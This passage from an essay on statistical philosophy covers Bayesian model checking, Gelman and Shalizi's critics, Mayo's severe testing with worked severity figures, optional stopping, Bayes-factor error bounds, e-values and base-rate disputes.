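Kruschke, a psychologist, simulated 50 points from a slightly curved line with some extreme outliers, and fitted a straight line with normal noise. The curve was visible in a plot. He tested for it with a statistic that compared the two end points with two points in the middle, and got a p-value of 0.116, too high to reject the straight line. He then added a curvature term, which was estimated at 0.23 with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26, so the curve was clearly real.

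Kruschke also tried the reverse. Starting from the correct model, he looked for an odd pattern in the outliers, made up a statistic to match it, and got a p-value of 0.032. By the usual standard he should have rejected the model that had produced the data. He therefore advises skipping the p-value, writing down a larger model that includes the suspected feature, and using Bayes's rule to estimate it.

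This argument is strong against p-values from badly chosen statistics. It gives less support to the claim that checking is Bayesian, because Kruschke's own procedure began when he looked at a plot and saw a curve. He suggests that perception may be Bayesian too, with the mind holding a prior over the patterns it can recognise, but he doesn't insist on this.

Some LessWrong readers gave the same reply. They argued that a model fails a check because somebody lacked the time or computing power to consider the alternatives, and that the remedy is a wider set of models. They saw looking at a plot as an informal comparison with the many models a brain can generate. One commenter in *Non-Bayesianism for Bayesians* added that setting some probabilities to zero can give a good, much faster approximation to the full Bayesian answer.

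The fixed-variance example supports them. When the sample variance is 2, the data are a few million times as probable if the true variance is 2 as if it is 1. Anyone who had given a variance of 2 a prior probability of one in a thousand would now be almost sure of it. The check also rejects a variance of 1, without using that prior, so it approximates a larger Bayesian calculation, as Yudkowsky's position requires. But people run checks because they don't know what the larger calculation contains, and until they know, they can't see that the check approximates it.

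When a reader of his blog made Kruschke's argument, Gelman conceded that treating model checking as an approximation to Bayesian inference might be fruitful. But he answered that he assigns no probabilities to hypotheses when he checks a model, and that the paper's purpose was to describe his own practice.

### What a failed check means

Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, also want to keep Bayesian inference central and add model checking to it. They point out a tension in Gelman and Shalizi's view of priors. If the prior is only a device for steadying estimates, it is unclear what the posterior probabilities mean, and so what a p-value calculated from them means.

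Gelman and Shalizi could say that the p-value only describes what the assumptions imply, whether or not anyone believes them. But they had praised strong assumptions because they create more opportunities for data to show that a model is wrong, and in *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’* (2013), they conceded that refusing to commit to a prior gives up some of those opportunities.

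Morey and colleagues propose that Bayesians state only the odds between models. Someone can think model A a million times as probable as model B without claiming that either is true. This avoids the false certainty but doesn't show whether A is any good, and they agree that people need model checks to find that out. They also doubt that checks are enough. In psychology, rival theories often lead to very different models that all fit the data badly in different ways, and a list of misfits doesn't show which theory is better.

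Mayo (2012) welcomes the paper in her comment, *The Error Statistical Philosophy and The Practice of Bayesian Statistics*, but denies that the checks are purely deductive. Predictions come from a hypothesis together with many background assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of these is wrong. Improbable data are not enough to reject a hypothesis either, because any exact sequence of ten tosses of a fair coin has a probability of one in 1,024.

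Mayo raises the same point against the voting example. The check showed that the first model was wrong somewhere, and the researchers immediately let the slopes vary by state. She asks how they had ruled out other causes of the misfit. For instance, observations that depend on one another can look on a graph like noise with the wrong shape. She advises listing every assumption and testing them in an order that separates one fault from another. She is less worried about using the data twice, which matters only if it changes how often the test misleads people.

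She also finds it odd that Gelman and Shalizi cite the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox as evidence that p-values exaggerate, because that conclusion relies on Bayesian probabilities for models, which they reject. I think this is a real inconsistency.

Her comment also raises the question of how large a misfit has to be before it matters, which Gelman and Shalizi couldn't answer. A small p-value doesn't show that a misfit is large enough to matter. If the true variance is 1.1 and the model fixes it at 1, a check on 10,000 observations will typically give a p-value far below one in a billion, yet intervals for new observations are only about 5% too narrow. Gelman and Shalizi say a misfit matters if it would spoil the conclusions someone wants to draw. But they admit in the rejoinder that they "still end up looking at p-values" or their graphical equivalent, and were still struggling with the problem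 in their applied work.

The statistician Stephen Senn raised a different difficulty in *Comment on Gelman and Shalizi* (2013). He imagined someone who believed in Gelman and Shalizi's final voting model from the start and used the same prior. This person would get the same posterior as Gelman and Shalizi, who arrived at the model only after rejecting others, which raises the question of whether both can be right about how uncertain they should be. And if the first model had happened to pass its check, treating it as known to be true would have understated the uncertainty. Gelman and Shalizi accepted the point and said they did not know how much it mattered.

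The last comment, *How to practise Bayesian statistics outside the Bayesian church* (Borsboom and Haig, 2013), points out that a statistical model is not the same as a scientific theory. If a model of IQ scores fails, the fault may lie with the IQ test rather than a theory of intelligence. Borsboom and Haig also think that people who revise a model are looking for an explanation of the misfit, which is neither deduction nor testing. Gelman and Shalizi agreed that they had no proper account of where new models come from.

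### From the homunculus to *Bayesian Workflow*

Gelman and Shalizi, in their reply to Kruschke, imagined programming an AI system to do all of Bayesian data analysis. It could easily fit models, and they could just about imagine it building larger models from a stock of parts. But they did not see how it could check a model without a "homunculus", a little person inside who looks at the real and simulated data and judges whether they differ. They were interested in automating this step and accepted that Kruschke might be right that a program could do it in a Bayesian way.

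Language models can now inspect a plot, describe what looks wrong and write code to test for it, which is much of what the homunculus was for. But this makes Kruschke's second example more worrying, because he needed only one made-up statistic to reject a correct model, and a program can try thousands.

Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2026) develop Gelman's approach into a textbook, *Bayesian Workflow book*. They present model building, checking and repair as a repeated cycle, with chapters on checking fitted models and on comparing and improving them. One case study includes a posterior predictive check of a model of how dogs learn. They also recommend testing the fitting procedure on simulated data, for which the right answer is known. They describe the book as a flexible framework rather than a checklist or cookbook, so it leaves much to the analyst's judgement.

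## 2018 to 2025: Mayo's severe testing

Gelman and Shalizi never settled how large a misfit has to be before it matters. Mayo addresses part of this problem with a method for working out how large a discrepancy the data support.

Mayo starts from the minimal requirement that data are not evidence for a claim if nobody did much that would have exposed the claim had it been false. A smoke alarm with a dead battery stays silent whether or not there is a fire, so its silence is not evidence that the house is safe. She developed this idea in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and built a general account of statistics on it in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). She took it from Popper, who gave theories credit for surviving serious attempts to refute them but never worked out what this meant for statistics. Unlike Popper, she thinks that surviving such an attempt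 is positive evidence for a claim.

In Mayo's 2018 book, a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and would probably have agreed less well if the claim were false. Severity is the probability that the data would have agreed less well in that case.

### Computing severity

In *Severe Testing* (2025), Mayo works through an example from the book. An inspector measures the temperature of some water 100 times. The mean temperature should be no higher than 150 degrees Fahrenheit. Single measurements have a standard deviation of 10, so the average of 100 has a standard error of 1. The observed average is 152.

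If the true mean were 150, an average this high would occur only about 2% of the time, so a significance test rejects the hypothesis that the mean is at most 150. Mayo then asks how far above 150 the mean is. For the claim that the mean μ exceeds some value μ₁, the severity is:

SEV(μ > μ₁) = Pr(average ≤ 152, if μ = μ₁) = Φ(152 − μ₁)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the true mean were 151, 84% of samples would average below 152, so the claim "more than 151" has a severity of 0.84. An average below 152 would be even more probable if the true mean were below 151.

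| Claim | Severity | Probability, from a prior centred on 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean exceeds 150 | 0.98 | 92% |
| Mean exceeds 151 | 0.84 | 50% |
| Mean exceeds 152 | 0.50 | 8% |
| Mean exceeds 153 | 0.16 | 0.2% |

So the data are good evidence that the mean exceeds 150 and poor evidence that it exceeds 153. The method also helps when a test does not lead to a rejection, as would have happened with an average of 151. The claim that the mean is below 153 would then have had a severity of 0.98, because a true mean of 153 would nearly always produce an average above 151.

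*Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019) collected short reviews of the book. One reviewer, the statistician Art Owen, saw no advantage in severity over a confidence interval. His view has mathematical support, because a list of severities contains the same information as a list of one-sided intervals at different confidence levels. Mayo answers that people usually report a single interval and treat every value inside it alike, although the data support some of the resulting claims much better than others.

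### Well tested and probable

Mayo gets 0.84 by supposing that the mean is 151 and calculating how the sample average would vary. The figure is not an 84% probability that the mean exceeds 151, because she assigns no probability to the mean, which would require a prior. The last column of the table uses a normal prior centred on 150 with a standard deviation of 1, which might suit an engineer who expects the temperature to be about right. With that prior, the posterior probability that the mean exceeds 151 is only 50%.

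The difference is clearest before anyone has taken a measurement. Both "above 151" and "at most 151" are poorly tested at that point, because neither has passed any test, but their probabilities must still add up to one.

With a flat prior, which treats all values of the mean alike, the probabilities and severities in this example are equal. Corey Yanofsky, a data scientist and another of the reviewers, noticed that this was true of all Mayo's worked examples, so a Bayesian would find the examples sensible anyway. He looked for a case where probability and severity differed and found one in trials that can stop early. In some of these designs, there is a real chance that severity never settles on the true value, however much data are collected. This is awkward for Mayo, because early stopping is central to her case against Bayesians.

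### Stopping when the data look good

Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a researcher tests it at the 5% level after each equal-sized batch of patients, stopping as soon as the result is significant. With one test, the chance of a false positive is 5%. With five tests it is about 14%, and with ten about 19%. If the researcher keeps testing indefinitely, a false positive is certain eventually. Frequentists can still test ten times, but they must require a p-value below about 0.01 each time to keep the overall rate at 5%.

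Savage and two colleagues acknowledged in 1963 that such a researcher would always succeed. But they accepted the likelihood principle, so they held that the stopping plan made no difference to the evidence. Mayo objects that this ignores how easily the researcher could have got the same result from a useless treatment.

Yudkowsky defends Savage's side in *Beautiful Probability* with a story about two medical researchers. One plans to treat exactly 100 patients. The other has staked a reputation on the treatment and plans to continue until the data show a cure rate definitely above 60%. Both stop after 100 patients with 70 cures. Yudkowsky argues that the researchers' private intentions make no difference to the evidence.

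This is the same disagreement as the one over Ann's and Ben's coin tosses, but more is at stake because the second researcher can keep collecting data until they look good. A Bayesian who ignores the plan should be able to show that doing so won't lead to constant mistakes.

### How often a Bayes factor misleads

In one important case, a Bayesian can show that checking the data repeatedly will rarely produce strong evidence against a true null hypothesis. In this case, the null is simple, meaning that it fixes the probability of every result. The alternative has a proper prior, one whose total probability is one, and the researcher chose it before seeing the data. If the null is true, the chance that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the researcher checks.

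The proof treats the Bayes factor as a gambler's money. Let p(x) be the probability of the data under the null and q(x) their probability under the alternative, averaged over its prior. If the null is true, the average Bayes factor is:

Σ p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1

The gambler starts with $1, makes bets that are fair if the null is true, and can never go into debt. If the gambler had more than a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, a plan to stop there would yield more than $1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets. In *E-values as statistical evidence*, Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) credit the general result to Ville in 1939.

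The bound holds because reaching a given Bayes factor requires a stronger result as data accumulate. Suppose the null is exactly zero, the alternative gives the mean a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has the same standard deviation. A Bayes factor of 20 then requires an average 3.3 standard errors from zero after 100 observations and 3.9 after 10,000, while an ordinary 5% test requires 1.96 at any sample size. The higher threshold makes real effects harder to detect. If the true mean is 0.2, 100 observations will pass the 5% test about half the time but will reach a Bayes factor of 20 only about 10% of the time.

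In Yudkowsky's story, treating the 100 patients as a fixed sample gives a p-value of about 0.025 against a 60% cure rate, which many journals would accept. But the Bayes factor is only about 2.4 if the alternative spreads its prior evenly over cure rates from 60% to 100%. A Bayesian with this prior would not consider 70 cures strong evidence, so the second researcher has not misled them.

Mayo mentions the bound but says it applies only when both hypotheses are single values. That is too restrictive, because the bound also holds when the alternative covers many values, if its prior is proper and fixed in advance. She is right that the bound does not protect a researcher who picks the alternative after seeing the data. Someone who always compares zero with the observed average will eventually get a Bayes factor of 20 even when zero is true.

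The protection also fails if the Bayesian uses a flat prior, which gives no special weight to zero. The 95% posterior interval is then the same as the usual confidence interval, and a researcher who keeps collecting data is certain to find eventually that it excludes zero, even when the true mean is zero. A subjective Bayesian can reject the flat prior because it does not add up to one, so nobody could hold it as a belief. But a proper bell-shaped prior has the same problem, because it also assigns zero probability to the mean being exactly zero.

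The statistician Jerome Cornfield answered in 1966 that anyone worried about wrongly rejecting the null must think it might be true, and should give it some prior probability. This restores the bound. Mayo replies that she objects to the error rate, whether or not she thinks the null is probable.

### E-values

Since about 2020, statisticians have used the same idea to build a general measure of evidence, the e-value. An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null is true. Every Bayes factor against a simple null is an e-value. Researchers can multiply e-values from successive studies, even if the decision to run the later studies depended on the earlier results. If the null is true, the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is still at most 5%.

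An e-value does not require a believable alternative. Chugg and colleagues give the example of using zip, the file-compression program, to test whether a string of 0s and 1s came from fair coin flips. If zip shortens the string by 10 bits, the e-value against fair coins is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Nobody has to believe that zip describes how the string arose. Gelman and Shalizi similarly wanted model checks that could reject a model before anyone had a better one.

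Chugg and colleagues compare e-values with p-values, likelihood ratios and Bayes factors on 21 criteria drawn from the rival schools of statistics. They conclude that e-values combine attractive features of the other three. But e-values usually need more extreme data than p-values do, and two analysts can choose different e-values for the same problem. A small e-value may only mean that the analyst bet badly, so it is not necessarily evidence for the null. E-values also do not generally obey the strict likelihood principle.

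This only partly helps subjective Bayesians. When the null covers many values, a Bayes factor's average is usually 1 only when taken over the prior on those values. It can therefore mislead more often than the bound allows when one particular value is true.

### Searching for a hypothesis

After well-known findings failed to replicate, many reformers proposed that scientists replace significance tests with Bayes factors. Mayo argues against this proposal in her 2025 paper. Besides optional stopping, she is concerned about researchers who choose their hypothesis after seeing the data. Suppose a useless drug fails in a trial, and the researcher then tests 20 independent subgroups of patients at the 5% level. The chance that at least one subgroup seems to benefit is 64%. The Bayes factor for that subgroup is the same whether the researcher searched for it or named it in advance.

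A Bayesian can give an arbitrary subgroup a low prior. Mayo thinks this misses the problem, since people can usually make up a plausible reason why that subgroup benefited. She objects that the search would probably have found an apparent benefit in some subgroup even if the treatment had no effect.

Critics have asked which claim such a search fails to test. Someone who tries every key on a ring may be bound to find one that opens the door, but still has excellent evidence that this key opens it. Mayo can answer that a wrong key almost never turns the lock, so even a long search will rarely produce a mistake, whereas each subgroup has a 5% chance of producing one. If so, the search alone doesn't discredit a finding, and she has to work out the error rate for the particular claim.

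She also objects that a Bayes factor can favour a claim only because its rival is terrible. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it gives an infinite Bayes factor in favour of "90% of swans are white", but it does almost nothing to rule out that only 30% are white. Mayo accepts that this is a problem for Bayes factor tests and not for all Bayesian inference. A Bayesian who starts with a flat prior over the proportion of white swans and sees one white swan would give only a 19% probability that at least 90% are white.

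### A Bayesian version of severity

Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a psychologist who develops Bayesian software, reviewed Mayo's book. He said he had not read it but expected to disagree violently with almost all of it, and that the only hope for a vague concept like severity was to make it Bayesian. He later co-wrote *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022), which argues that a test is severe when the competing hypotheses make specific and clearly different predictions.

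They illustrate this with two treatments for post-traumatic stress. A vague hypothesis puts the success rate below 50% for treatment A and above 50% for treatment B. A specific one puts A between 20% and 30% and B between 70% and 80%. They compare each with a model that allows any rates. If a quarter of A's patients and three quarters of B's recover, the specific hypothesis gets a Bayes factor of 4.4 with four patients per treatment. The vague one gets only 3.9, even with twenty per treatment. Popper's idea that risky predictions deserve more credit thus follows from ordinary Bayesian arithmetic.

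Van Dongen and colleagues also propose that researchers calculate, before an experiment, how often it would produce misleading evidence. In one design with 36 people per group, a real effect of moderate size would produce misleading support for the null hypothesis 9.6% of the time and an inconclusive result 55% of the time. With 190 people per group, these figures fall to 0.2% and 1%.

However, van Dongen and colleagues also accept that once the data are in, the severity of the test makes no difference to the Bayes factor. Mayo rightly objects that this contradicts their definition of evidence, which requires a low chance of misleading results. To be consistent, they would have to treat error rates as a guide to designing experiments, not as part of the evidence.

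Their objection to Mayo's own formula is weaker. They note that "the mean exceeds 153" would still have a severity of 0.16 if the normal temperature were 100 degrees, even though an average of 152 would then plainly call for action. Action would be justified because 152 is so far above 100, but that average still would not be good evidence that the mean exceeds 153.

### A positive test for a rare disease

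Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Someone picked at random tests positive. Among 100,000 people, all 100 who are ill would test positive, but so would 4,995 who are healthy, so the probability that this person is ill is about 2%. Yet the claim that this person is ill seems to have passed a severe test, because a healthy person would have tested negative 95% of the time.

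The philosopher Colin Howson argued in 1997 that such cases show that Mayo's reasoning is unsound, because anyone who infers illness from a positive result will nearly always be wrong. The philosopher Peter Achinstein argued more cautiously that passing a severe test is not a good enough reason to believe a claim, and that people want reasons to believe.

Mayo replies to Howson that frequentists use base rates when they have them. The patient is a random draw from a population with a known rate of illness, so a frequentist should apply Bayes's rule. Significance tests are for hypotheses that have no such frequency. Dethier (2025) agrees with her in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* and shows that the founders of frequentist statistics made the same distinction.

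Dethier argues against Achinstein that people also want knowledge, which takes more than a high probability. The owner of one ticket in a lottery of 10,000 can be 99.99% sure that it will lose. Many philosophers deny that the owner knows this, because the owner would believe the same thing even if the ticket were the winner. Error probabilities measure how far a method would respond to the truth, so they measure something people have reason to care about. This is a good defence of severity, but a doctor deciding whether to treat the patient still needs the 2% probability.

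Mayo also reverses the example. Suppose only one student in 1,000 in a poor town is ready for college, and a student called Isaac passes a readiness test that is wrong for 5% of ready students and 5% of unready ones. A Bayesian who uses the town's rate as the prior still gives Isaac only about a 2% chance of being ready, so he had almost no reason to take the test. Mayo will not apply the town's rate to Isaac, because he is a particular person and not a random draw.

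Dethier thinks this will persuade only people who already lean towards frequentism, and notes that a subjective Bayesian can choose another prior. Mayo is right to worry about where such a rate comes from and whether it fits Isaac. But if the rate is accurate and a college knows nothing else about the town's students, most of those who pass the test will still be unready. A college that ignores this will make many mistakes.

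### Is the theory finished?

To calculate severity, someone has to choose how to measure the distance between the data and a hypothesis. In the temperature example, statistical theory favours the sample average. Fletcher (2019), in *Of War or Peace?*, points out that many problems have no single best choice, and that different choices can lead to different verdicts on the same data. Mayo replies that other people can scrutinise the choice. Fletcher answers that they need a standard for doing so, and that until someone supplies one, it is unsettled whether severity is as objective as she says. The Bayesian statistician Christian Robert complained that the book only covers models with one or two unknowns, and said he had no idea how to apply severity to complex ones. Gelman's voting models, which have separate slopes for every state, are complex in this sense.

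In *Deborah G. Mayo*, a review of the book, Sterkenburg (2019) finds it unclear what a person gains from a severe test. Mayo says what is gained is not a belief, and a single significant result is not enough, but she does not say exactly when results start to count and leaves much of this to expert judgement. Sterkenburg worries that this could make it harder to hold experts to account, when holding them to account was one of the main purposes of severity.

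Gelman said he was still struggling with the book's key ideas. He agreed with Mayo that the most basic principles of statistics concern how well methods perform over repeated use, but he disliked her focus on p-values and false-positive rates. He "would not quite say that statistical inference is severe testing", but he thought severe testing was a crucial part of it.

### One-off forecasts

Many people who use Bayesian reasoning want the probability of a single future event, such as whether a particular bank will fail next year. Mayo has said that claims about a particular sample are not statistical hypotheses, but she applies severity to Isaac, a single case. Isaac's case differs from the bank's failure because he either is or is not ready now, and his test has known error rates. An audit of the bank's accounts could likewise severely test claims about its present condition, but nobody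 can run such a test on next year's failure.

The forecaster can be tested. Suppose someone has made 100 independent forecasts with 90% confidence, and 90 came true. If only 80% of such forecasts came true in the long run, there would be a more than 99% chance that fewer than 90 would come true. The claim that the forecaster is right more than 80% of the time has therefore passed a severe test. Applying this result to the bank assumes that the new forecast is like the old ones, which the record cannot test.

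A Bayesian needs a similar assumption but gets a probability, which severity does not provide. A depositor can weigh that probability against the cost of moving their money. The owner of the lottery ticket has no test to rely on either, but would be sensible to sell it for more than one ten-thousandth of the prize.
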